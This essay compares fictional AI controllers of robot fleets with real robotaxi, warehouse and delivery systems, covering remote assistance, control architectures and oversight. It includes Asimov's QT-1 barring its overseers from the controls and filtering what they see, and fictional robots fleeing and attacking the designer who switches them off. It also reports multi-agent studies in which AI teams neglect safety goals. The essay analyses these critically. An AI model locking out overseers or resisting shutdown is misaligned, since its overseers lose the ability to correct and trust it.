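# Fictional AI controllers of robot fleets compared with real ones: oversight and reliability

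## What a fleet controller is, in stories and in practice

A fleet controller is whatever directs many machines at once. In science fiction it is usually a character, such as a master robot or a ship's computer, while in the robotaxi, delivery-robot and warehouse fleets of 2025 and 2026 it is a mix of software and people. Writers described how such controllers could fail long before robot fleets existed, and one early example is detailed enough to check against engineering practice.

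Isaac Asimov's "Catch That Rabbit" appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1944, according to the Locus index. Its controller is a mining robot, DV-5 or "Dave", which directs six smaller robots on an asteroid. The six are practically parts of Dave, like fingers, and Dave sends them orders through a "positronic field" that nobody at the manufacturer understands. The team is designed to work without supervision, and Dave passed every laboratory test. On the asteroid, however, the team keeps returning without ore when nobody has watched the shift, and Dave cannot remember why.

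Two field engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have to find the fault. Powell tests Dave for two hours on arithmetic, mechanical reactions and ethical problems, and finds nothing wrong. He then installs a screen to watch the mine from his desk, and sees all seven robots marching in formation. The marching stops when a human comes near. One of the subsidiary robots can tell him only that each episode began at a hard moment, such as a threatened cave-in, when an order to march arrived before they could carry out an earlier order.

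So the engineers stage an emergency by blasting down the tunnel roof near the robots, but they also bring down the roof over themselves. They are trapped and watch the robots dance towards them and then away. Powell shoots one of the subsidiaries, and Dave at once answers the radio and comes to dig them out.

Powell attributes the failure to overload. In ordinary work, at least one of the six robots is doing something routine that needs no close direction. In an emergency, Dave must give orders to all six at once, and "something gives". Dave copes when only five robots are left. Having a human nearby also helps, because Dave then needs less initiative. For a lasting repair, the two men plan to find the circuit that a six-way order strains but a five-way order does not, though they get no further than planning.

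### The four layers of a real fleet

A company that runs robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) divides Dave's job among four layers. The layers differ mostly in how quickly they have to act.

Onboard autonomy is the software that lets each machine sense, decide and move without waiting for outside instructions. Car companies call theirs an automated driving system, and it works in fractions of a second. Central fleet-management software assigns jobs, routes and charging, and sends updates. For remote human assistance, people in an operations centre respond to queries the machines send, typically within seconds. Engineers change the software over days or months.

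The fleet operator is the company that runs the fleet and is responsible for it. Under new California rules, police can cite the company for a moving violation when the car has no human driver, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

Much of the public detail about which decisions remote staff make and which the vehicles make comes from seven companies' letters to Edward Markey, a United States senator, who asked them in February 2026 to describe their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. They send it advice, which it follows "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". The other companies gave similar answers, with one large exception at Tesla. All seven were describing their own products to a politician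 who was investigating them, and had reason to stress how independent their vehicles are. They also refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

#### One robotaxi trip

Waymo, for example, had about 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities at the time of the letters. When a passenger orders a car in the app, central software picks one without a human dispatcher and gives it a pickup point and a destination. The onboard software then drives the car, choosing lanes, keeping its distance and braking for obstacles. In its reply to Markey, Waymo stressed that its remote agents do not monitor a car, or a group of cars, in case something goes wrong.

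When the car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle across its lane, it sends a request for help. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed alone. Assignment software matches the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. If an answer arrives in time, the car can use it or reject it.

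In an example from Waymo, a human agent suggested a path around a problem, and the car's software chose when to take it. The car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in that path. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged.

The agent then goes back into the pool, and the next request may come from any other car. Only about 70 agents are on duty at a time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and each sees a few seconds of a trip. At the end of the ride, an agent may check whether the passenger has left the car clean. If the car crashes, a separate team in the United States talks to the police and the rider and arranges the tow truck. A passenger can cross a city without any human following the journey.

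If the connection drops, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely. Stopping in a live lane counts, but stopping on the shoulder is better.

The fourth layer takes no part during the trip, but engineers settled much of the trip beforehand by deciding what the car would treat as ambiguous and which suggestions it would refuse. Waymo reports that it checks the refusals in every software release. Aurora's staff review recordings of remote sessions to improve the product, so a session with one truck can later lead to a change in every truck.

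#### Advice and driving

The word "remote" covers two different jobs. In remote assistance, a distant person responds to a query from the machine or suggests a path, while the machine keeps driving itself. In teleoperation, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates.

AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, defines remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary, also excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention, so preventing an imminent crash is not the remote assistant's job. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, makes a comparison with horse riding on her site Robotics Through Science Fiction. A cowboy sets the speed without telling the horse when to lift each leg, and the horse works out a gait to suit the ground.

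Engineers classify a vehicle differently depending on whether a remote operator drives it or only instructs it. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard levels of driving automation gave the example of a car stuck behind an obstacle. If someone in the operations centre drives it past with a joystick, the car is Level 3, which still relies on a human to take over. If the person sends instructions and the car drives itself past, it is Level 4.

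Real systems do not fit the definitions neatly. Markey's office found that Tesla's remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is a slow form of teleoperation. Tesla added in its reply that the car must be at a standstill when this direct input begins. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. It had not used the tool outside training. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, the vehicle can itself propose an action outside its pre-approved behaviour, which a person then approves.

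The car's ability to reject a remote assistant's advice does not guarantee a good decision either. Markey's office cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that acted on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. By Waymo's account of its design, the onboard software made the final decision and could have rejected the information.

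#### One sidewalk delivery

A sidewalk delivery goes through the same layers at walking pace. In a generic case, central software matches a dinner order to a robot the size of a picnic cooler and chooses the route. The onboard software steers around pedestrians and stops the robot when it needs to wait. If a construction fence blocks the whole sidewalk, the robot stops and requests help, and a remote worker either points out a way around or, where the company allows it, drives the robot past. If the fence will be there for a month, someone also updates the map. The customer unlocks the lid with a phone, and central software then sends the robot to another restaurant or back to a charger.

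The main difference from a car is that a slow, light robot can stop almost anywhere without much danger, although it can still block a wheelchair ramp. This makes it easy for the robot to ask for help or hand the controls to a person. Both are harder for a car in moving traffic, which is one reason robotaxi companies leave so much of the decision to the car's onboard software.

### What Dave combines

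Set beside these fleets, Dave holds several jobs at once.

| Decision | Robotaxi fleet | "Catch That Rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| How to move in the next second | Onboard autonomy | The subsidiary, on Dave's orders |
| Which machine does which job | Fleet-management software | Dave |
| What to do about something unusual | Onboard autonomy, sometimes with remote advice | Dave |
| Whether to change the controller | Engineers | Powell and Donovan |

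Dave also digs, and one of its blackouts begins while it is handling a tough outcropping in Tunnel 17. The subsidiaries have their own brains, but Asimov describes these as tuned mainly to receiving orders and rather fumbling at anything else. When Dave seizes up, the mine loses the robot that assigns the work, gives advice and supplies most of the judgment, and six working robots fall into step behind the faulty one.

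When a robotaxi fleet's help desk is overloaded, by contrast, most cars keep driving, and those whose requests for help go unanswered wait or pull over. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says that when its remote staff get too busy, it can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option works like Powell's remedy, by cutting the number of machines until the controller can keep up.

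In engineering, the span of control, or fan-out, is the number of robots that one supervisor can handle before they start to wait for attention. Dave can handle five in an emergency, although the company sold him as able to handle six. Course correction is changing what a machine or fleet does after it has started, which can mean a stop, an override, a restriction or a software update. People other than the fleet operator can also make these changes. For example, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lets the state's vehicle regulator limit a fleet's size, location and speed. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many machines together because they share something, as Dave's subsidiaries share a single controller. Dividing the controller's work among four layers does not make robotaxis independent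 of one another, because they still share software, maps and phone networks.

Groups of robots are also classified by how they make decisions. Under centralized control, one decision-maker computes the actions of all the robots. Under distributed control, each robot decides for itself from local information and messages. A swarm is many similar robots whose joint behaviour arises from local rules, with no central controller. The robotics laboratory IRIDIA adds that a swarm uses no external infrastructure, so by that definition a fleet that depends on an operations centre is not a swarm. The handbook chapter *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* (2008) also lists hierarchical and hybrid designs. "Hybrid" best describes a robotaxi fleet, because jobs are assigned centrally and each car makes its own driving decisions.

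Dave's team is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether it contains one robot or seven. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) distinguishes a principal intelligence with dispersed sensors and limbs, each with some lesser intelligence of its own, from a set of complete robots under some form of coordination. Asimov's engineers call the subsidiaries fingers, as if they were parts of one robot, but their employer has sold the team as a mining crew. Real robotaxis are separate, complete robots, since each can finish a manoeuvre or find a place to stop with no remote operator connected. By the usual definition, they are still semi-autonomous as long as they sometimes need a human. Winfield's glossary in *Foraging Robots* defines a fully autonomous robot as one that carries out its entire mission without human control or intervention.

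### How to judge a story

To judge whether Asimov's story is right about controllers, we should ask whether a real system with the set-up it describes would fail in the same way, and whether the same cure would work. Marking Asimov down for the positronic field, or up for imagining robot teams in 1944, has little to do with that.

Clarke reads Asimov's stories as thought experiments on a design rather than as literature. He concedes that this may seem unfair to a writer of entertainments, but argues that practising engineers took the stories seriously. Joseph Engelberger, whom Clarke credits with building the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to his teenage reading of *I, Robot*, the collection that includes "Catch That Rabbit".

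Murphy uses the same idea in her teaching. She began giving extra credit for science-fiction stories and films in her AI and robotics courses in the 1990s, she recalls in Robohub's *The best sci-fi books that describe how robots really work* (2022). "Catch That Rabbit" is one of six stories in her anthology, *Robotics Through Science Fiction*, which introduces each story with a note and follows it with a discussion. The publisher calls the stories "admittedly fanciful" case studies to accompany more serious study. A newer book, listed on her site's *Books* page, does the same with all nine stories from *I, Robot*. In her articles for the journal *Science Robotics*, she typically asks when a topic first appeared in fiction, what the author predicted and what the author got right.

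Robin Murphy often finds that fiction gets robots partly right. Texas A&M Engineering's *Bringing fact to fantasy* (2019) reports her view that fiction wrongly assumes that robots learn as easily as people and that learning leads to sentience. But she credits fiction with recognizing how hard it is to get a robot to learn the correct thing. In the novelette "Callahan and the Wheelies", robots that learn by trial and error come to associate their designer with being switched off, so they run away from him and attack him. Through the same mechanism, real robots with incomplete goals have learned to walk on their elbows. Murphy (2019) writes that *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm, gets the individual technologies right "but misses the aggregation". Any story about a fleet can make the same mistake, since the whole can be wrong even when every part is plausible.

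A controller that works all day without incident does not make much of a story. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order, and he was pleased that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed. The number of rebellions and breakdowns in fiction is therefore no evidence of how often real fleets fail. The popularity of the single central brain is also weak evidence about real fleets. Murphy observes in *When three robots are better than one* (2024) that writers tend to assume one, and it is particularly convenient when the plot involves a computer trying to take over the world. A story can still be right or wrong about how a given cause leads to a failure.

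By that standard, "Catch That Rabbit" also gets a mixed verdict. The marching is a fictional embellishment. Powell guesses that it is Dave twiddling its fingers, but real software that runs out of capacity tends to stall, queue or drop requests. The characters themselves cannot explain the positronic field, so it cannot be tested.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes robots as tightly coupled systems in which failures often emerge from interactions among components. Powell tests only one component, Dave's brain. He spends two hours in his office, away from the mine and the six subsidiaries, having Dave recite prime numbers and extract cube roots. Dave does all of it perfectly, and Powell concludes that the brain is sound, although the test never required Dave to give six orders at once.

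## One central brain or many local ones

Dave fails because one brain has to direct six robots at once. A designer could give Dave a bigger brain or move the decisions into the subsidiaries, so that no single brain has to direct all six. *Cooperative Mobile Robotics*, Cao, Fukunaga and colleagues' survey of the field's early years, calls this choice the most fundamental decision in designing a robot group.

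Suppose two robots approach the same crossing on a warehouse floor. Under centralized control, one planner has already timed their trips so that they arrive a few seconds apart. Under distributed control, the robots decide which goes first by exchanging messages or following a rule such as giving way to the right. In a hybrid system, a central planner sets their routes, but the robots still decide which goes first at the crossing. Cao and colleagues also describe hierarchical groups, in which a local master makes the decisions for its part of the floor. They count these as decentralized because no master controls the whole floor.

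A swarm is a narrower category than a distributed fleet. Murphy (2019), in *Swarms Fortnight*, reserves the word for identical robots that do a job by sheer numbers, don't communicate directly and generally don't recognize one another. At the crossing, such a robot would slow down for another robot as it would for any obstacle. Robots that recognize one another and deliberately divide the work are a cooperating team. The Engineer's *Hive hopes* describes Swarmanoid, a European project whose flying, climbing and wheeled robots signalled to one another. Its engineers called it a swarm, but by Murphy's definition it was a team.

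### The droid control ship

For Murphy, *The Phantom Menace* (1999) shows that in a centralized system "the centralized controller is the weakest link." In the film, the Trade Federation invades the planet Naboo with battle droids that depend on a ship in orbit. Naboo's pilots cannot get through the ship's shields, but Anakin Skywalker accidentally flies a fighter into its hangar and destroys the reactor from inside, which disables the droids across the battlefield.

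The argument has four premises:

1. Each droid needs a live signal from a controller to keep working.
2. All the droids depend on the same controller, which has no backup.
3. An enemy or an ordinary fault can knock that controller out.
4. A droid that loses the signal has nothing useful to fall back on.

If all four hold, one hit disables the army. But the first premise has little to do with where the decisions happen. The droids walk, aim and chat among themselves, apparently without instructions for each step. Matarić (2007), in *The Robotics Primer*, counts a machine as a true robot only if it acts on its own decisions, and the droids would probably pass until the signal stops. The ship mainly keeps them switched on. Droids that did all their own planning would collapse in the same way if they needed the signal to stay on, while an army that received a complete central battle plan every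 morning could fight on until evening. So the scene is a good argument against constant dependence on one transmitter. Central planning usually creates some of that dependence, though designers can choose how much.

The Federation could have bought a second ship as a spare. The spare would need different software, or the same fault could disable both.

The third premise is hard to deny, since anything can break, but calling the ship the "weakest link" is slightly misleading. It is the best-defended thing in the battle, but the whole army depends on it. If 1,000 droids each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a battle, the army loses about ten of them on average and practically never loses them all. If the droids never fail on their own but the ship has a 1% chance of failing, the average loss is still ten droids per battle, but the army loses all 1,000 in about one battle in 100 and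 none in the rest. A company that can easily replace ten robots might not survive losing its whole fleet at once.

Real fleets differ most from the film on the fourth premise. A warehouse robot that loses contact can usually stop, which is tolerable in a closed building but would be fatal for a soldier. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. Fallbacks can also fail, as happened during a robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

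Roboticists accepted the case against central control early, on little evidence. Cao and colleagues report that researchers widely claimed decentralized groups were more fault-tolerant, more reliable and easier to enlarge. In a footnote, they add that they had found no centralized systems in a field with well over 200 papers. The claim may well have been right, but that literature had nothing to compare decentralized groups with.

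### What a joint plan buys, and what it costs

Local rules can fail even when every robot follows them correctly. If four robots reach a crossing from four directions and each gives way to the one on its right, all four wait forever. Jams build up in a similar way when twenty robots each pick the shortest route, all through the same aisle, and none can detect the queue until it has joined it. A planner with access to every robot's position and destination can hold one robot back at the crossing and send some of the twenty by a longer route.

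Central planning takes much more computation as robots are added. On a floor of 100 cells, a planner has 100 possible positions to consider for one robot, 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations for two, and up to 100^10, or 10^20, for ten. About 6.3 × 10^19 combinations remain even if no two robots can share a cell. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 3,000 years to go through all 10^20. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots also have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint moves at every step. These figures are upper limits because a clever search skips most of the combinations, but each extra robot still multiplies the limit for positions by 100.

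Practical planners avoid the joint search by planning for one robot at a time and then dealing with the clashes. In prioritized planning, the program ranks the robots. It gives the first robot its shortest path and reserves each cell on that path for the time the robot will be there. Each later robot gets the best path that avoids all earlier reservations. With 100 cells and 50 time steps, the program has 5,000 combinations of place and time to search for each robot, or 50,000 for ten robots.

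This saving has a drawback, because a robot planned early can take a path that leaves a later one stuck. Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor five cells long and one cell wide, with a single passing bay beside the middle cell, and each needs to reach the other end. If the first robot drives straight through, it reaches the middle before the second can get into the bay, and they meet head-on. The same happens if the ranking is swapped. Both could get through if the first waited a step or two, but a planner that always gives the first robot its shortest path does not allow the wait.

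Conflict-based search repairs such clashes more carefully. Every robot first gets a path as if it were alone. The program then looks for a clash, say robots 3 and 7 both in cell 42 at second 12, and makes two copies of the plan. One copy bans robot 3 from that cell at that second, and the other bans robot 7. In each copy, only the banned robot gets a new path. The program continues with whichever copy has the least total travel, splitting it again at the next clash, until it reaches a copy without any. In the standard version, this plan has the least total travel of any clash-free plan. The search is quick when robots seldom meet, but on a crowded floor the number of copies explodes.

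*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, lists both methods among the most successful until recently. It adds that such methods often work well for abstract robots but struggle to scale to realistic ones, which have dynamics and physical limits.

### Auctions for jobs

A fleet also needs a way to decide which robot does which job. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net, a method that does this without a permanent controller. Many robot auctions follow its outline.

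A machine that has a job to assign acts as its manager. It broadcasts a description of the job, the requirements for taking it on and a deadline for bids. The machines that receive this work out how much effort the job would take, which for a robot might be measured by the distance it has to drive, and the suitable ones send bids. The manager compares the bids and awards the job to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can also split the job and auction the parts, acting as the manager for those. If a winner stops responding, the manager can announce the job again.

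This spreads out the calculation, since each robot needs to know only its own position and workload. Because the manager's role belongs to a job, there need not be a control ship to blow up. (A company that runs every auction on the same server has built one anyway.)

But auctioning jobs one by one can waste a lot of driving. Along a straight aisle, for example, job B might be at 0 metres, robot 1 at 30, job A at 50 and robot 2 at 90. The manager announces job A first. Robot 1 bids 20 metres and robot 2 bids 40, so robot 1 wins. Robot 2 must then drive 90 metres to job B, for a total of 110. A central planner that looked at both jobs together would send robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, for a total of 70. The robots could get the same result by bidding on combinations of jobs, but ten jobs already make 1,023 possible bundles, so the auction starts to run into the central planner's problem.

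### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, for a network of more than 300 sites. In its April 2026 letter to shareholders, it still gave the size of the fleet as "over one million". Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon's robotics business, gave much the same figure in an Ars Technica interview, relayed by the Chinese business publication Huxiu in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (October 2026). Most of these robots move things around, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick things up.

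Each warehouse floor has its own fleet of perhaps a couple of thousand robots, so no single system steers a million of them. *DeepFleet* describes a floor as a network of known locations and permitted moves between them. A centralized coordinator assigns the jobs, and a robot can drive forward, make a quarter or half turn, load, unload or wait. Even in this orderly setting, the paper reports jams, deadlocks and waves of traffic that delay the robots unless someone anticipates them.

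DeepFleet is a family of four AI models that forecast this traffic. Amazon knows which algorithms its robots run, so it could in principle simulate the floor instead. But Amazon explained on its research site that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. A trained model can estimate how the traffic will develop with less computing power.

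The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that the models had not trained on, forecasting 60 seconds ahead. One measure was congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 with no interference, the delay is 20%. The model that did best on most measures predicted this share with a relative error of 3.4%, and its predicted paths were off by about 9 metres on average.

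That model predicts each robot's next action using only the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest locations and 100 nearest objects, then builds up the state of the whole floor from these predictions. A much larger model, which treats the whole floor as an image, got the congestion share wrong by 187%. The models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using local information. Still, the result suggests that most of what matters to a warehouse robot happens close by, even when the forecast covers the entire floor.

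Amazon's announcement compared DeepFleet to a city's traffic management system and promised a 10% improvement in the fleet's travel time. The research site gives the same figure for what the models can already do, but says Amazon is initially using them to predict congestion, with job assignment as a longer-term goal. The paper measures how good the forecasts are, but not how much time they save. The 10% is therefore best read as Amazon's own claim about a system that makes forecasts to help a central planner and is still some way from doing the planning itself.

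A closed warehouse suits central planning because Amazon controls nearly everything in it. The map is complete, the robots have few possible moves, and the other traffic is mainly Amazon's own robots, whose destinations are known. If a plan goes wrong, the robots can stop. On a street, a robotaxi company controls only a small part of the traffic. It cannot reserve a junction for a particular second, because a cyclist might be there, so the car has to check as it arrives. Amazon's Proteus robot faces a milder version of this problem because it moves carts through areas where employees walk.

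Unexpected problems also occur on a closed warehouse floor. According to Huxiu, people had to take over about 19.4% of the requests to Vulcan, one of Amazon's picking arms, because its software could not find a way to do the pick. The shelf then has to make an extra trip, which adds traffic across the floor.

### Lem's leaderless machines

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem twice imagined machines with no central controller to attack. In *The Invincible* (1964), a starship crew lands on a planet dominated by clouds of tiny metal "flies", descended from machines that an alien expedition left behind. A single fly is harmless, but when threatened, the flies gather in enormous numbers, and their combined magnetic fields wipe the memories of people and robots. Destroying large numbers of flies brings the crew no closer to winning, because no fly controls the others.

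In Lem's *Peace on Earth* (1987), humanity has moved its military robots to the Moon, where they keep evolving out of sight. Murphy's Robohub review, *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), explains Lem's idea that robots evolve from large to small. Each robot becomes a collection of tiny, simple machines that can combine into a larger, more intelligent form.

Swarm research supports the leaderless part of *The Invincible*, so the crew's frustration has a sound technical basis. Alan Winfield, the British roboticist whose glossary defined full autonomy, told The Engineer that an insect colony has no "brain-ant" directing the others. A robot swarm built this way should keep working after losing many members, though possibly more slowly and less efficiently. Experiments with faulty robots have found limits to this tolerance.

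The robots' tiny size is a bigger problem. Murphy objects that Lem dismisses the limits on power and communication, which both get worse as robots shrink. In *Swarms Fortnight*, she lists "don't hold your breath" among roboticists' names for shape-changing swarms.

Lem also had an easier job than an engineer, because nobody designed his flies. They evolved over a very long time as the clouds that behaved uselessly died out. An engineer has to choose rules for the individual robot and hope that they produce the right group behaviour, and when The Engineer interviewed Winfield there was no general method for choosing them. Simulations were unreliable because swarms that worked on a computer behaved differently with real wheels and gearboxes. Winfield also did not know how to guarantee that a swarm would never do the wrong thing. Most projects at the time used 10 to 100 robots.

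A swarm is also better suited to jobs where individual mistakes matter little. Winfield points out that some leaf-cutter ants always carry their bit of leaf the wrong way, which does no harm because one bit is as good as another. The same mistake would matter in a warehouse, where a customer is waiting for a particular parcel.

### Teams of software agents

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 directly compared single AI agents with groups of them. The agents were language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and neither study involved robots.

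In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program had to treat 27 of them to meet the first goal, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to give up one goal or the other, and the researchers measured how many cases the finished program caught.

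With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How safely a model behaved alone therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave.

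The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own module, and teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent, noticed fewer of the missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's estimated advantage. The explanation fitted the news task less well. Another Claude model classified the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation.

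These teams already had a central figure, a manager who divided and assigned the work but could not edit the program. Nobody was responsible for making sure the whole program was safe. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file.

In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, the agents had different people to please. Several users shared something scarce, and either one coordinator acted for all of them or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The coordinator came out ahead in all four settings. In the fourth, a shared order or booking, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The scores for Claude Opus 5 in the other three were:

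| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a release (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 70% |

The reasons varied. With the computing budget, more agents did nothing as the teams grew. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the shared bookings, agents often checked out before a colleague's message reached them. At the clinic, Opus 5's team did better when it could not send messages and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes.

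Better instructions and software checks also reduced failures without a central coordinator. Giving every clinic agent three extra instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the team's success rate from 70% to 95%, higher than with the coordinator. When software blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

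The percentages do not apply to robot fleets, because a warehouse robot follows a fixed protocol and cannot decide that someone else should deal with a blocked aisle. The causes are more relevant, since robots also compete for chargers and crossings and can act on a message that arrived too late. The lesson about the safety lead applies first to the engineers, who can otherwise repeat Powell's mistake of testing one part alone.

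Identical software is another problem for any fleet without a coordinator. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to spread themselves over limited services. Agents that all received the same random number left more capacity unused than agents that each received a different one. Robotaxis with the same software and the same traffic report could likewise all choose the same detour.

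Neither agent study tested what happens when the coordinator breaks down. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or failed, and Paliskara and colleagues left out episodes in which the AI provider's service failed. Their results show how well a single coordinator can plan while it is running, but the Trade Federation's droid army failed because its central controller stopped working.

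## Delegation: who decides, and what the overseers can see

Delegation means handing over a decision while keeping responsibility for it. A restaurant owner can let the chef choose the fish, but customers who fall ill will still blame the restaurant. Likewise, people who hand decisions to a robot fleet still have to answer for the results, whether one central program makes those decisions or each machine makes its own.

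A person who works with a semi-autonomous machine can drive it, advise it or review its work afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | What the person needs to see | What happens if the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives | The person | A live view with very little delay | The machine carries out the mistake |
| A person advises | The machine | Enough of the scene to answer a question | The machine may or may not catch the mistake |
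| A person reviews | The machine | A complete and honest record | A faulty machine stays in service |

Most fleets combine them.

### Leaving QT-1 in charge

In Asimov's "Reason" (1941), the overseers go from the first arrangement to the last within days. Powell and Donovan, the engineers who later struggle with Dave, run a space station that beams solar energy to the planets, and they have assembled a robot, QT-1, to take over from them. QT-1 refuses to believe that two soft creatures who fall unconscious every night could have built something better than themselves. It decides that the station's energy converter is "the Master" and that Earth does not exist, and it converts the other robots to this religion. After Donovan spits at the machinery, QT-1 bars both men from the control room.

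Then an electron storm hits the beam. If the beam strays by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it will burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. The men watch from a window but cannot tell whether it is holding steady. Afterwards QT-1 brings Powell the day's readings as a kindness, and he finds that the beam never strayed by more than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, a hundred times less than the danger level. QT-1 says it merely kept the dials balanced, as the Master wished.

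Powell concludes that QT-1's beliefs make no difference. He suggests sending new robots of the same model to learn the religion from QT-1 before they run other stations. He tells the engineer who relieves him only that QT-1 is "pretty good".

Powell has a decent argument. The job has a precise measure of success, and QT-1 met it under severe conditions. It used the same information as the men, who had also steered by dials and graphs. Powell explains the success by Asimov's First Law, which makes robots protect humans. He reasons that QT-1 obeys the law by holding the beam steady, whether or not it knows that anyone is at the other end. QT-1 also believes, correctly, that it is better at this than the men, so the same law would lead it to lock them out. If the men had forced their way back to the controls during the storm, Earth would probably have been in more danger.

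But one storm is very little evidence. If a robot gets through *n* similar, independent storms without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level. For one storm, that is 95%. Powell would need about 300 storms without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%, which is still high when a failure burns hundreds of square miles.

A larger sample would not settle the matter either, because good results cover only the situations that have come up. During a storm, "keep the dials balanced" and "keep Earth safe" call for the same actions. But if the receiving station on Earth caught fire and its crew asked for the beam to stop, QT-1 would see no reason to stop it, because the dials would still be balanced and it thinks the crew is imaginary. Powell's theory about the First Law gives little reassurance here, since QT-1 would have to accept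 that there are people to protect.

The men have also lost the means to act on what they find. Powell is still responsible for the beam and expects a long spell in the Mercury mines or a penitentiary if it strays, but QT-1 controls the room, the other robots and the delivery of the readings. If the beam had strayed, Powell would have learned of it from the review, after the fire. Watching in person would not have guaranteed a better picture, since a robot may behave differently when watched. Dave, for example, later fails only when nobody is looking.

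### The vehicle chooses when to ask

Robotaxi companies mostly describe their remote staff as advisers who leave the final decision to the onboard software. In Motional's reply to Markey, a car that meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area stops and sends a request for help with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

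Motional also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they show that the cars need help with different problems but not how much less help they need overall.

Remote staff see only part of what happens. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects, and see what it plans to do, but they play no part until it sends a request. Tesla's staff work through a queue and cannot connect to a car whenever they like. Motional's agents have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the cabin. These limits exist for good reasons, including passengers' privacy, but a car that makes a mistake with high confidence won't send a request, so the people who might notice the mistake never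 look. Powell similarly depended on QT-1 for his readings.

Tesla is the exception because its staff can also drive, at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla describes this in its reply as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad spot. Staff can also nudge the car a short distance forward or back, reboot its systems or change its destination. A nudge is hard to classify as either driving or advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) had already warned the companies in its letters that operating a vehicle and issuing it specific directives can be hard to tell apart in practice.

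### What the seven companies would not disclose

Markey asked in his letters how many remote sessions took place per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None of the seven companies gave either figure.

Waymo gave the fullest explanation. It wrote that its cars resolve most questions before an agent answers, so a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of how well they drive, and that competitors could use the figures to track its progress. The point about raw counts is fair. A car that asks for help whenever it is slightly unsure will look worse than one that continues without asking, and publishing the count could encourage companies to build cars that don't ask when they are unsure. But this doesn't justify withholding the share of sessions in which a person changed the plan, because a cautious car that asks many unnecessary questions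 would do well on that measure.

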